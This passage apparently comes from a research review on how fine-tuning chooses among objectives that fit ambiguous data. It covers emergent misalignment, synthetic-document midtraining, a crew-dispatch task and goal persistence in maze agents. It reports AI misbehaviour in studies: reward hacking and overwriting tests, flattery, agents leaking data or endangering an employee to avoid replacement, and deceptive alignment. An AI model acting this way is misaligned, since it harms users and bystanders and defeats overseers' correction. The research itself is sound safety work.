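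The training data were natural text and fit both objectives only approximately. In about 90% of the training pairs whose second sentence reused words from the first, the first sentence implied the second. A model could therefore score well either by checking for shared words or by working out who did what to whom.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary test pairs, and any two agreed on 93% of the examples on average. McCoy and colleagues then tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where relying on the shared words gives the wrong answer. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some models relied on the shared words every time, while others used sentence structure, though not reliably.

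*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later analysis of these models by Juneja and colleagues. The models that used sentence structure lay in a separate basin of the loss from those that relied on shared words. Within a basin, a path of low loss connects one model's weights to another's, but moving between basins means crossing weights with a higher loss. The models all started from identical pretrained weights, so small chance differences in fine-tuning were evidently enough to determine which basin each one reached. Saying that pretraining favours one objective therefore means that fine-tuning reaches it more often, which takes more than one run to test.

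### Old bird names and bad advice

In chat models, the competing objectives often differ in scope. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley, Cocola and colleagues fine-tuned models to give outdated names for birds. The models then answered questions unrelated to birds as if it were the 19th century. The training examples fit both a narrow objective, "use old names for birds", and a broad one, "answer as someone in the 19th century would". In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues group this result with a better-known one called emergent misalignment.

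Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning a model on bad behaviour in one narrow area makes it behave badly in many others. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ways to make money quickly. Its first three suggestions were serious crimes, while the original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables. The objectives "give bad advice about cars" and "give bad advice" both fit the training data.

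Pretraining could naturally explain both results. Pretraining text contains many passages by people who used the old bird names and held the other beliefs of their time, but very few by people who were modern in every respect except their bird names. Similarly, fictional villains usually behave badly in more than one area. A model that has learned these patterns already has a compact way to produce the broad behaviour, but the narrow behaviour is an unusual combination that it would have to learn in fine-tuning.

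OpenAI looked for such a ready-made behaviour inside GPT-4o. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity down into features, many of which people can interpret. They expected the relevant features to have formed during pretraining, so they trained the autoencoder on the activity of the base model, before any fine-tuning. One feature became much more active after fine-tuning on incorrect answers than after fine-tuning on correct ones. In the pretraining text, it responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

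Raising the feature's activity made the original model give misaligned answers. Lowering it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, almost completely after training on insecure code but only partly after training on bad legal information. This is better evidence than a correlation, since the researchers changed the feature themselves. But the intervention was crude, and some answers became incoherent or broke off. The partial effect in the legal case also suggests other features matter.

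There are also reasons to be cautious about emergent misalignment itself. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduces it but finds it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data. In its experiments, a handful of good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but most of the apparent reversal came from a difference in response length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as robust across model families and fine-tuning methods, but adds that the reason for its breadth is still contested.

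### Training the narrow solution on purpose

Soligo, Turner and colleagues compared the two readings directly, first in the post *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025) and then in a 2026 paper with the two halves of the title reversed. Ordinary fine-tuning on bad medical advice produced models that misbehaved broadly. To get a model that gave bad advice only on medical questions, they had to add a penalty to the loss:

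L = L_medical + β × D.

Here L_medical is the usual loss on the bad medical answers. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's probability distribution over answers is from the original model's on other subjects, and β sets the strength of this penalty. With the penalty added, the model learned the narrow behaviour. This shows that the network can represent a narrow solution, even though ordinary training doesn't reach it.

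They then compared the efficiency and stability of the narrow and broad solutions. To measure efficiency, they scaled the learned change to the model up or down and measured the loss on the medical data at each size. The broad solution reached a lower loss for a change of the same size. To measure stability, they disturbed each solution and measured how much its loss increased. The broad solution's loss increased less. The broad solution was therefore better at the medical task itself, even though the task did not require bad behaviour elsewhere.

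Two objectives that prescribe the same actions can still have different losses. A model with the narrow objective has to decide whether each question is medical, and any doubt raises its loss. Suppose a model with the broad objective gives the demonstrated answer a probability of 0.9 on every training question, and the narrow model does the same when it treats a question as medical. The broad model's average loss is then −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. If the narrow model mistakes one question in 20 for a non-medical one and gives the demonstrated answer a probability of only 0.01 there, its average loss is about 0.33.

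Even if a language model hardly ever fails to recognise a medical question, slight doubt can raise the narrow model's loss. If it is always 95% sure that the question is medical and mixes its two kinds of answer accordingly, it gives the demonstrated answer a probability of about 0.856, for a loss of 0.156, which is still worse than 0.105. It is not known whether such doubts account for the measured difference, since the model could perhaps treat doubtful cases as medical with little downside. One test would be to check whether the narrow model does worst on questions that are only partly medical, such as one about a pain in the jaw.

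This argument explains why an unconditional rule might prevail over a conditional one once the model has both. It does not explain why "bad advice" is a single rule covering medicine, money and crime. Regularities in pretraining text are still the more likely explanation for that.

The way researchers made the data could also have favoured the broad reading. Another language model wrote the bad medical answers, following a short instruction to be subtly harmful. Learning to follow that instruction everywhere might be easier than learning to follow it with an exception. Zhang and colleagues instead used human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum, fine-tuning one set of models on the most downvoted answers and another on the most upvoted. The downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so the effect does not require machine-written data. But the upvoted answers also caused some,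 which suggests that part of the effect is a general loss of earlier safety training rather than a broad reading of bad examples.

### Can training settings select the narrow reading?

Zhang and colleagues also tried to reach a narrower solution without an added penalty. They fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for the size of the training steps, including some that repeatedly raised it to move the model out of its current solution. They looked for a run that had learned the advice at least as well as another but behaved better elsewhere. On their original 24 test questions, the largest such advantage was about 17 points out of 100. On a larger set of 320, it shrank to about 2 points, so the first figure was probably noise. They tested only one model and one dataset, and a different kind of change to training might still have worked.

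Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, tested a wider range of settings on five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned the models on unsafe advice in one subject, such as medicine, and measured how often the models gave unsafe advice in that subject and in others. Across models and settings, the two rates followed roughly the same line:

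Φ⁻¹(p_out) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(p_in).

p_in is the rate of unsafe answers in the training subject, and p_out is the rate in another subject. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The slope β measures how strongly unsafe answers spread to the other subject. With made-up values of α = −0.5 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe advice in the other subject 31% of the time. If the medical rate rose to 84%, the other rate would rise to 54%.

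Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the weight decay mostly moved a model along its line, so these settings could reduce the spread only by also reducing what the model learned in the training subject. In one 14-billion-parameter model, the slope for a given pair of subjects varied by at most 0.13 across the weight decay values tested.

Restricting fine-tuning to certain layers did change the slope. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained models on medical advice and tested them on do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 if they updated only the first three layers and 0.37 if they updated only the last three. Updating the last layers gave the lower slope in 48 of 50 comparisons. Among models that had learned the medical behaviour well, those with only their last layers updated gave fewer unsafe answers elsewhere. Pretraining therefore makes the broad reading the default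 but not inevitable, since the result also depends on which layers fine-tuning can change.

The results for excessive flattery were different. Models that learned to flatter users on legal questions did so at nearly the same rate on finance, security and sport, whichever layers were updated. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that flattery generalises more easily, but they do not identify what in pretraining would make it do so.

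### Does the explanation predict results in advance?

The claim that fine-tuning selects the reading pretraining made easiest to learn can become circular. If the only evidence that a reading was easy to learn is that the model learned it, the claim can never be wrong. The efficiency and stability measurements avoid this because they compare two solutions by something other than which one the model learned. But the researchers had to train both solutions before measuring either, so the comparison explains a result they already knew.

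In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the original model's internal activity on 822 test prompts before fine-tuning and calculated how far each prompt lay from the average of the training prompts. After fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts nearer that average. Over 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

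The −0.73 makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the noise, and they reported the network layer that worked best, although many others showed the same pattern. In three of the four datasets, nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. That cannot explain the result with insecure code, where they found no such link. Zhang and colleagues predicted scores for individual questions from the activity before fine-tuning, and their predictions explained 20% to 50% of the variation.

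Li and colleagues take their results as evidence against the idea that fine-tuning switches on a general evil persona. When they simply instructed the models to be evil, harmfulness had no consistent relation to distance. They also compared the internal directions that separate harmful from harmless answers in different fine-tuned models. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from a model fine-tuned on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

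These findings are compatible with a weaker version, in which pretraining supplies several broad patterns of bad behaviour and the training data determine which one fine-tuning strengthens and where it shows most. They are evidence against a single switch that works the same way everywhere. Misalignment also depended on the form of the data, dropping by an average of 52.5% when the same content was presented as code instead of advice.

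Distance ranks the prompts on which broad behaviour will appear, given that a model has learned some broad behaviour, but it does not predict whether the model will learn the broad objective or the narrow one. The line that Mukherjee and colleagues found, when fitted to four of their models, predicted the fifth model's results with a median R² (the share of variation that a prediction accounts for) of 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for flattery. It has a similar limit, because using it requires other fine-tuned models for the fit and the new model's rate in the training subject.

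Extractability still comes closest to predicting, before fine-tuning, which objective a model will learn, and the evidence for it comes from classifiers with one intended feature and one cue. In chat models, the best evidence of a cause comes from an experiment that changed the model before training it on the target behaviours. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers gave a model a role, such as "Playful Mentor" or "Competitor", through a text placed before each prompt. They expected behaviour learned in a role to spread further if the role was closer to the model's default persona. To bring the role closer, they trained the model, while in the role, to continue 8,000 ordinary web texts as it would have done by default. They then trained it on the target behaviours.

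The first stage contained none of those behaviours, but it made them spread more widely in all nine conditions. For reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, the measure of narrowness fell from 34.6 points to 2.0 in the Competitor role and from 18.5 to −0.1 in the Playful Mentor role. The researchers had predicted the direction of the change but not its size. With other target personas, the effect varied by behaviour.

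## Does reading about one objective beforehand decide the choice?

Ordinary pretraining text favours one objective by accident. Researchers can also favour one deliberately, by training a model on documents about it before fine-tuning on ambiguous data. When the fine-tuning data fit both objectives perfectly, this earlier training has often decided which one the model followed. But the effect differs a lot between models, and a few fine-tuning examples that favour the other objective can cancel most of it.

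The documents are usually synthetic, meaning that another language model writes them, and they imitate ordinary text such as memos, news articles and forum posts. Researchers call training on them midtraining when it comes between pretraining and fine-tuning.

Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, fine-tuned models on general statements together with examples. The statements shifted the models' predictions even when the examples contradicted them, but the shift was small and grew surprisingly little between models of 330 million and 175 billion parameters. *Training on Documents about Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI company Anthropic, used whole documents instead. Some models were trained on documents saying that Anthropic's assistant Claude often engages in reward hacking, and others on documents saying that it never does. In one test, the next stage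 of training rewarded only correct formatting, which is consistent with both descriptions. Models trained on the documents saying Claude often reward hacks then flattered users more and occasionally tried to overwrite the tests for their code. More ordinary fine-tuning removed the worst of these behaviors.

### Two explanations for one taste in cheese

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) applied the method to ambiguous data in *Model Spec Midtraining*. A model specification is a document in which a developer sets out how a model should behave and why. The researchers wrote two specifications for Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. Both gave the assistant the same tastes in cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. But one explained these tastes by a preference for affordable things, and the other by a preference for American things.

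One copy of the base model read synthetic documents about the affordability specification, and another copy read documents about the America specification. Both were then fine-tuned on the same chats, in which the assistant expresses the cheese preferences. Those chats fit either value, as well as a liking for certain cheeses with no wider value behind it.

The tests covered topics other than cheese. The model that had read about affordability preferred cheaper items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The model that had read about America endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues repeated the training with four random seeds. Since the fine-tuning data were identical, the difference must come from what the models had read beforehand.

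The two values had separate tests, however, one about prices and one about politics, so a model could in principle score high on both. Asking it to choose between a cheap foreign product and an expensive American one would be a stricter test of which value it had learned.

### How much did the cheese data add?

Documents about a patriotic assistant don't fully explain why a model becomes more patriotic, because the cheese data also contributes. Li and colleagues found that models trained on the documents without the cheese chats showed the values less strongly than models trained on both.

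Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated the experiment on six models and made the comparison more exact. Let T be the strength of the value in the test. If reading changes how a model interprets the cheese data, it should make more difference to a model that gets those data than to one that does not:

(T_both − T_cheese only) − (T_documents only − T_neither) > 0.

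For example, suppose the scores are 0.30 with neither, 0.45 with documents only, 0.35 with cheese only and 0.60 with both. Reading then adds 0.25 when the cheese data follow and 0.15 when they do not, so the expression equals 0.10. The actual values were:

| Model | Affordability | America |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | −0.040 | +0.160* |
| Gemma | +0.115* | +0.043* |
| OLMo | −0.008 | +0.092* |
| Qwen | −0.025 | +0.020 |
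| Mistral Nemo | +0.199* | +0.010 |
| Granite | +0.084* | +0.062* |

An asterisk marks values whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero, though the interval for Gemma and America barely does. So reading changed the effect of the cheese data in about half the cases, and the pattern differed between model families. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral Nemo, the models that had read about America were more pro-American without the cheese data than with it.

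When Baines and colleagues repeated the experiment, they had to approximate some of the original data and scoring code, which were not public. They also trained each model only once per condition, so their intervals leave out the variation between training runs. But their results make the cheese experiment look less general than it first appeared. In several models, much of the apparent choice between two readings of the cheese data was an effect of the documents.

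### A rulebook against the lowest price

Baines and colleagues also designed a test in which the two objectives conflict directly. It is set in an invented world where AI clerks assign trading runs to ships' crews. One objective, Coin, is to pick the crew with the lowest total quote, which leaves the most profit because the payment for each run is fixed.

The other objective, Charter, ignores price. A crew qualifies only if its skill is at least the run's difficulty, it has completed fewer than three runs that week, and it holds any specialty the run requires. The run goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest runs that year. Ties go to the crew that has waited longest since its last run, then to the one with the most deferrals that quarter, then to the one with the lowest registry rank.

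In one training example, a run of difficulty 4 needs three sailors for five days. A crew called Kest, with skill 5, asks for a fee of 40, a rate of 20 per sailor per day and a supplement of 65, for a total of 40 + 20 × 15 + 65 = 405. The next cheapest crew, Uvara, asks for 510 and has skill 2. Kest is the cheapest crew and the only one that qualifies, so both objectives select it. If Uvara had asked for a fee of 35 instead of 235, its total would have been 310, and Coin would have selected it, while Charter would still have selected Kest.

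For each objective, the researchers produced about 47.5 million tokens of documents (a token is a word or part of a word). A planning model chose the titles and audiences without being given either objective, and both sets of documents followed the same plan. A control model was trained only on ordinary text. All models then received general instruction training, followed by training on 8,192 ambiguous assignments. They were tested on 3,000 assignment decisions for which Charter and Coin required different choices.

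The first number in each cell below is the share of decisions that followed Charter, and the second is the share that followed Coin. In the remaining cases, the model picked another crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Model | Read about Charter | Read about neither | Read about Coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 12% / 80% | 9% / 84% | 9% / 84% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 65% / 29% | 22% / 69% | 12% / 81% |
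| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 75% / 20% | 43% / 47% | 12% / 84% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 110 billion | 90% / 7% | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% |

Reading about one objective beforehand had almost no effect on the smallest model's choice but largely decided the biggest model's. The two larger models also read more of the documents, 190 million tokens counting repeats, compared with 50 million for the two smaller ones. With 50 million tokens, the 27-billion-parameter model followed Charter 62% of the time, about as often as the 12-billion-parameter model. Increasing the amount from 190 million to a billion tokens produced no further gain for GLM-4.5-Air.

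Most of these figures come from a single training run. The 27-billion-parameter control followed Charter in 26% to 43% of decisions, depending on how much ordinary text it was trained on, which should make no difference. Gaps of about ten points may therefore be noise, but the 53-point gap between the two GLM models is far too large to be noise.

The ambiguous examples had a substantial effect here, which they often did not in the cheese experiment. Before seeing any assignments, the GLM model with the Charter documents followed Charter in about 45% of its readable answers, against 37% for the control. After the ambiguous assignments, the figures were about 90% and 37%. The gap grew from 8 points to 53, even though the assignments contained no evidence for Charter over Coin. This may be partly because the model had to learn the task before it could apply what it had read. The Coin documents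 had a clearer effect on their own, with a gap of 26 points over the control before the assignments and 37 after.

### Knowing an objective or reading about oneself

The cheese documents taught the model about affordability or patriotism, but they also described Llama, the assistant it would soon be trained to act as. The pro-America set includes invented surveys of Llama's tastes, audits of its behaviour and guidelines for its persona, which link its liking for American cheeses to its support for America. Fine-tuning then taught the model to answer as Llama and to like those cheeses. Perhaps the model just filled in the rest of a character it had already read about. If so, the experiment would provide little evidence about models that know of an objective but have never read that it is theirs.

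The Dispatch results show that documents can influence which objective a model learns without naming that model. The documents describe AI clerks in an imaginary trading world and never mention Gemma or GLM. But the clerks are still AIs, and fine-tuning then gives the model exactly their job, so it could easily treat the descriptions as being about itself.

If some results were weaker because the models did not identify themselves as AI dispatchers, reminding them should help. Baines and colleagues took Gemma models trained on the Charter documents and told them at test time that they were AI dispatchers. This did not noticeably increase Charter choices, although supplying the full text of the rules did. Adding phrases such as "AI dispatch clerk online" to the training answers also made little difference. A cleaner test would use documents in which only human clerks follow the Charter.

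Reading that an objective is its own is also not enough to make a model adopt it. In Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026), researchers trained Gemini 3 Flash on documents that described Gemini as having certain good traits. Their early models became better at naming the traits when asked about important values, but did not reliably show them in conversation. Later versions improved on most of the safety tests, often adding to the gains from chat fine-tuning. The researchers needed many weeks to achieve this and did not isolate which of their changes mattered.

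Baines and colleagues found an even larger gap between what models know and what they do. They compared two GLM models that had read the same Charter documents. The first then trained only on ambiguous assignments, while 2% of the second's assignments favoured Coin. In chat, the two models knew the Charter about equally well and were about equally likely to put rules above profit. When assigning crews, the first followed Charter 90% of the time and the second 13%. Asking a model about its objective is therefore a poor substitute for testing it on assignments where the two objectives favour different choices.

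The form of the documents also mattered. About half of them worked through a concrete case, and the rest described the practice in general terms. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the full set raised Charter choices from 22% to 65%. General descriptions alone, matched for length, raised them to 37%, an increase about a third as large. For Coin, the worked cases made little difference (81% with them and 79% without, compared with 69% for the control).

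This complicates the distinction between reading and practice. A document that takes four crews through the rules and names the winner is close to a training example, even though it looks like a memo. The researchers also did not prevent the documents from including cases where Charter and Coin disagree, so some documents may have supplied the separating examples that the fine-tuning data lacked.

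### What if a model reads about both objectives?

The cheese and Dispatch models each read about one of the two objectives. A model might choose an objective because it has recently read so much about it, which could explain part of the result. The documents also came late in training. *Alignment midtraining for animals*, a study of documents about compassion for animals, notes that the material a model learns last may be especially prominent in its memory, which could exaggerate such effects.

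One test would be to give the same model equal numbers of documents about both objectives. If familiarity decides the choice, the model's choices should move back towards those of the control. The documents could also say that the model's own assistant follows the Charter while a competitor's assistant takes the lowest quote. If the model still favoured the Charter, the cause would be which assistant the documents linked to each rule, because the model would know both rules equally well. Both objectives would need the same amount of worked detail, since the amount mattered so much for the Charter.

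A model clearly doesn't need to have read about an objective to follow it. The GLM control had never read about the Charter, yet after ambiguous fine-tuning it followed the Charter in 37% of the test decisions. It had evidently learned at least some of the rules from the training examples, in which the chosen crew always qualified. Reading equally about both objectives would not guarantee an equal split, because the models already differ in how strongly they favour low prices.

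### From cheese to agents facing replacement

Li and colleagues also tried their method on agentic misalignment, in which a model acting for a user or company harms others to protect itself or its goals. In the test, the model handles a company's email, discovers that it may be replaced, and can try to prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee. The fine-tuning data contained only simple, one-question conversations, which fit both a general commitment to good conduct and one limited to such conversations.

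The documents explained a specification on self-preservation, which covered how fear of termination can distort judgement and why an AI should distrust its own arguments that the end justifies the means. The specification also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The researchers started from finished chat models rather than the base models used in the cheese experiment.

For comparison, they used a form of deliberative alignment, which fine-tunes a model on good answers together with the reasoning that leads to them. The rates of misaligned behaviour, averaged over four seeds, were:

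| Model | Before | Deliberative alignment | Documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues retested the released models and got similar rates for Qwen2.5, 48% and 3%. For Qwen3 they measured 14% and 11%, an advantage of only about three points for the documents. The documents' large benefit over deliberative alignment therefore appears mainly in Qwen2.5.

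The advantage also depends on the amount of fine-tuning data. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. Qwen2.5 models that had read the documents needed about a fortieth as many conversations to do as well as those that had not. For Qwen3, the fraction was about a sixtieth when the fine-tuning answers contained no reasoning and a tenth when they did. With the most data and with reasoning included, Qwen3 came close to zero misalignment whether or not it had read the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference, though a harder one might. These results come from one seed per condition.

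Three further specifications, all with the same five core rules, tested whether explaining a rule helps. One stated only the rules, another explained the values behind them, and the third expanded them into detailed subrules of the same total length as the explanations. Explanations and subrules both reduced misalignment, but explanations were better at preventing the model from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify a harmful act. On Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules. On Qwen3, it fell from 6% to 0% with explanations and to 2% with subrules.

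This supports the idea that reasons help a model apply a rule to new cases, but it doesn't isolate the effect of reading. The researchers matched the amount of documents and fine-tuning data across the specifications, which is weaker than using the same fine-tuning data throughout. More subrules also helped, so some of the benefit comes from coverage.

### How much survives later training?

Only 164 of the 8,192 examples (2%) turned the GLM model with the Charter documents towards Coin. Baines and colleagues also ran the opposite test, giving the model with the Coin documents 164 examples that favoured Charter. That model went from 92% Coin to 46%.

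The paper describes this as a reversal in both directions, but the second model still chose Coin slightly more often than Charter (46% to 38%). The documents also still had some influence. With the same 2% of Charter examples, the control followed Charter 77% of the time, twice as often as the model that had read about Coin. The effect was much smaller in the opposite case. With 2% of Coin examples, the control followed Charter in 5% of decisions, compared with 13% for the model that had read about the Charter.

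The contaminated Charter model chose the Charter crew less often as that crew became more expensive relative to the cheapest. After purely ambiguous fine-tuning, price had made little difference. A few separating examples had thus produced something like a mixture of the two objectives, in which the rules still counted but low prices could outweigh them.

The same weakness appeared in agentic misalignment, to a lesser degree. When 2% of the fine-tuning conversations contradicted the specification, Qwen2.5's misalignment rate rose from 6% to 31% if it had read the documents, and from 44% to 65% if it had not. With 20% contradictory conversations, the model that had read the documents returned to 67%, its rate before any of this training. Qwen3 did not return to its original rate until 80% of the conversations were contradictory. Li and colleagues had reported a smaller rise for Qwen2.5, but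 their misalignment rate started at about 50%, which left less room for an increase.

Fine-tuning can weaken the effect of reading even when none of its examples contradict what the model read. In another experiment, models read documents covering all eight unusual rules of Python 4, a fictional programming language. They were then fine-tuned on programs that used only four of the rules. These programs fit both "write Python 4" and "write Python with these four changes". As fine-tuning went on, the models used the other four rules less.

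The effect of the Charter documents also depends on the training method. Baines and colleagues added that effect to a Gemma 4 model and trained it on ambiguous assignments in two ways. After training on supervised examples, the model chose Charter clearly more often than a control did. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the two differed by only 8 points, and both preferred Coin. When the model could reason in writing first, it sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

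Results from a more realistic training process are also discouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) compared three copies of a model about the size of the company's o4-mini. One read 230,000 documents in which AIs behave well, another read the same number in which AIs behave badly, and the third read neither set. All three then had extensive reasoning training on mathematics, code and factual questions, with no safety training. Good and bad AIs can solve an equation equally well, so this training largely fit either kind of behavior.

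The documents came from Tice and colleagues (2026), who had found that models chose well on about 75% of multiple-choice questions after reading about well-behaved AIs, and on about 60% after reading about badly behaved ones. OpenAI found a smaller difference in the same direction on those questions. The two copies mostly scored alike on chat tests, and all three were indistinguishable on average on tests of agents.

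In some chat tests, both sets of documents improved behaviour, including the one about AIs behaving badly. The researchers suggest that documents of either kind may make alignment more prominent to the model, which then learns good behaviour more easily in later training. If that is right, the documents' subject mattered more than what they recommended. The documents were also fictional scenarios about AIs in general, and the later training was unrelated to them. In the Dispatch experiment, by contrast, the ambiguous examples were cases of the task that the documents described.

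Even fine-tuning on unrelated subjects may remove the effect. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), a model trained on documents about compassion for animals scored 77% on a test of such compassion, compared with 40% for instruction tuning. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 more training examples on other subjects.

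## Does having pursued one objective beforehand decide the choice?

A model can also practise an objective before the ambiguous stage, instead of reading about it. In small maze-running networks, much of what an agent valued after its first training stage survived the second, and what survived could prevent the agent from learning the objective it would otherwise have learned. Language models also keep part of what they practised, but how much depends on the later training method.

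### Is the old goal kept or replaced?

In *Sticky goals* (2022), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger proposed experiments on a special case, where the new training rewards only a step towards the model's existing goal. The model might keep that goal and take the step as a means to it, or it might adopt the step as its new goal.

Hubinger proposes an experiment in Minecraft. An agent first learns to build houses out of diamonds in one particular area. Fine-tuning then alternates between two phases. In the first, the agent is rewarded for collecting diamonds but cannot enter the building area. In the second, it gets no rewards and can act freely. While the area is closed, "collect diamonds to build houses with" and "collect diamonds" lead to the same actions, so the data from the first phase fit both objectives. The second phase tests which one the agent learned, because only an agent that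 kept the old goal should resume building. Hubinger adds that the agent may have to be stopped from gathering diamonds in this phase, since otherwise it might never go back to building.

In the other experiment, a language model first learns to imitate 4chan, an anonymous message board, and is then trained until a second network cannot distinguish its comments from those on Reddit's politics forum. The model might end up imitating an ordinary Reddit user, or a 4chan user who is posting on Reddit. The test is whether it ever returns to 4chan's style where the original pretrained model would not use it.

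Hubinger is interested in the question because of deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves as its training requires only because this serves some other goal. A model may first learn goals that correlate with reward. Later, it may know enough about its training to score better by aiming directly at whatever training rewards. Training could produce this change by replacing the old goals, or by making them long-term, so that the model pursues reward as a means to them. The second outcome is more likely if existing goals are hard to replace.

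He also argues that complex training objectives favour deception, whatever the baseline stickiness. Making an old goal long-term should take about the same change to the model whatever the training objective, while writing a new goal into the weights takes a larger change the more complex the goal is. One respondent objected that a deceptive model also has to represent what training rewards. The answer was that the model can work this out each time from general knowledge, which any capable model needs anyway. The objector replied that an honest model could do the same. The proposed experiments would measure the baseline stickiness but would not resolve this dispute.

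The replies were mostly sceptical about the Minecraft experiment, but they were written without results. One commenter offered a 10-to-1 bet against stickiness, predicting that the agent would not build diamond houses more than 90% of the time. The reason given in a follow-up was that the agent would be poor at reasoning from ends to means, so it could not connect diamonds with a goal of building houses. In another reply, a commenter asked for separate evidence that something, such as a skill, can survive the fine-tuning, because otherwise a missing house might only show that nothing survives.

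### Mazes with one or two training stages

Brown and Young tested a simpler kind of persistence. In their mazes, pursuing the second target does not help an agent reach the first. If the first target still affects the agent's choices, the cause must be what the first stage of training left in the network's weights.

Each episode used a new 8×8 maze in which every square had a 20% chance of being a wall. The agent saw the maze as an image, earned 1 point for reaching the target and lost 0.1 points for every other move. Each target was black, red or blue and shaped like a cross, diamond, plus sign or ring, giving 12 possible targets.

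The researchers trained one agent on each target. They then trained copies of each agent on each of the eight red or black targets, leaving out blue because the results should mirror those for red. This produced 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents. They trained more agents in mazes that also contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298.

The 24 objects in the 276 test pairs included two shapes that no agent had seen in training. They also included green objects, although no target had ever been green.

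To summarise an agent's choices, Brown and Young used Elo scores, which chess organisations use to rank players. Every object gets a score V, and the probability that the agent chooses A over B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400)).

The agent chooses A about 76% of the time when A leads by 200 points, and about 91% of the time when A leads by 400. To cover episodes in which the agent reached neither object, the researchers treated "no object" as another competitor with a score of zero. An agent is therefore more likely to ignore an object with a negative score than to go to it.

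These scores can describe an agent well only if its choices are coherent. An agent that preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses would not fit any set of scores. The researchers divided each agent's pairings into four groups, fitted the scores to three of them and predicted the choices in the fourth. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs, excluding those where the two rates differed by less than 10 percentage points. This accuracy shows only that the choices fit a ranking, which a simple attraction to certain visual patterns could also produce.

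### What the first target leaves behind

Averaging the scores of all objects that share a feature, such as being red or being a cross, gives a score for that feature. By this measure, shape usually influenced the agents more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect and black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black. But the feature an agent preferred depended on the particular shape and colour it was trained on. An agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds, while an agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses.

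The effects of the first stage persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses but also kept strong preferences for blue objects and diamonds. To check that this was not peculiar to one agent, Brown and Young took features that appeared only in the first target and compared their scores with those in matched agents, whose training was the same except that the first target had a different feature in its place. The scores were much higher in the agents that had trained on the feature, whether or not the two targets shared their other feature.

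Agents whose targets had covered more features also pursued more kinds of object in general, which could inflate the scores of features from the first stage. This probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because the matched agents had usually trained on similar numbers of features.

When two successive targets shared a feature, training on the first affected how much agents valued the features of the second. An agent trained only on the ambiguous red cross learned to prefer crosses. An agent first trained on a red diamond valued crosses much less after the same red-cross stage, and its preference for red became stronger. Across the two-stage agents, a shared feature gained value, and the second target's other feature gained less than it would have without the overlap.

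The learning curves suggest why. When an agent's target changed, its reward often fell sharply and then recovered. In some cases it did not fall sharply, because the new target had a feature that the agent already pursued. An agent that goes to the red cross because it is red already earns the reward, so the reward does little to teach it about crosses. The effect resembles gradient starvation, except that the agent had learned to pursue the favoured feature in an earlier stage of training.

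Psychologists call a similar effect blocking. If an animal has learned that a tone predicts food, it learns little about a light that later accompanies the tone, because the tone already predicts the food. The Rescorla–Wagner model explains this by making each change in association proportional to the gap between the outcome and what all the signals present together predict. It inspired Brown and Young's model of how training changes an agent's values.

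The order of the stages mattered when the targets shared a feature. Crosses, for example, often ended up with a much lower value if they appeared in the second target than in the first. When the targets shared no features, reversing the order made no strong difference.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young's model, which they call latent policy gradients, predicts an agent's preferences from a description of its training. The network has 4.8 million weights, but the model replaces them with ten adjustable numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes in the tests. It uses three quantities:

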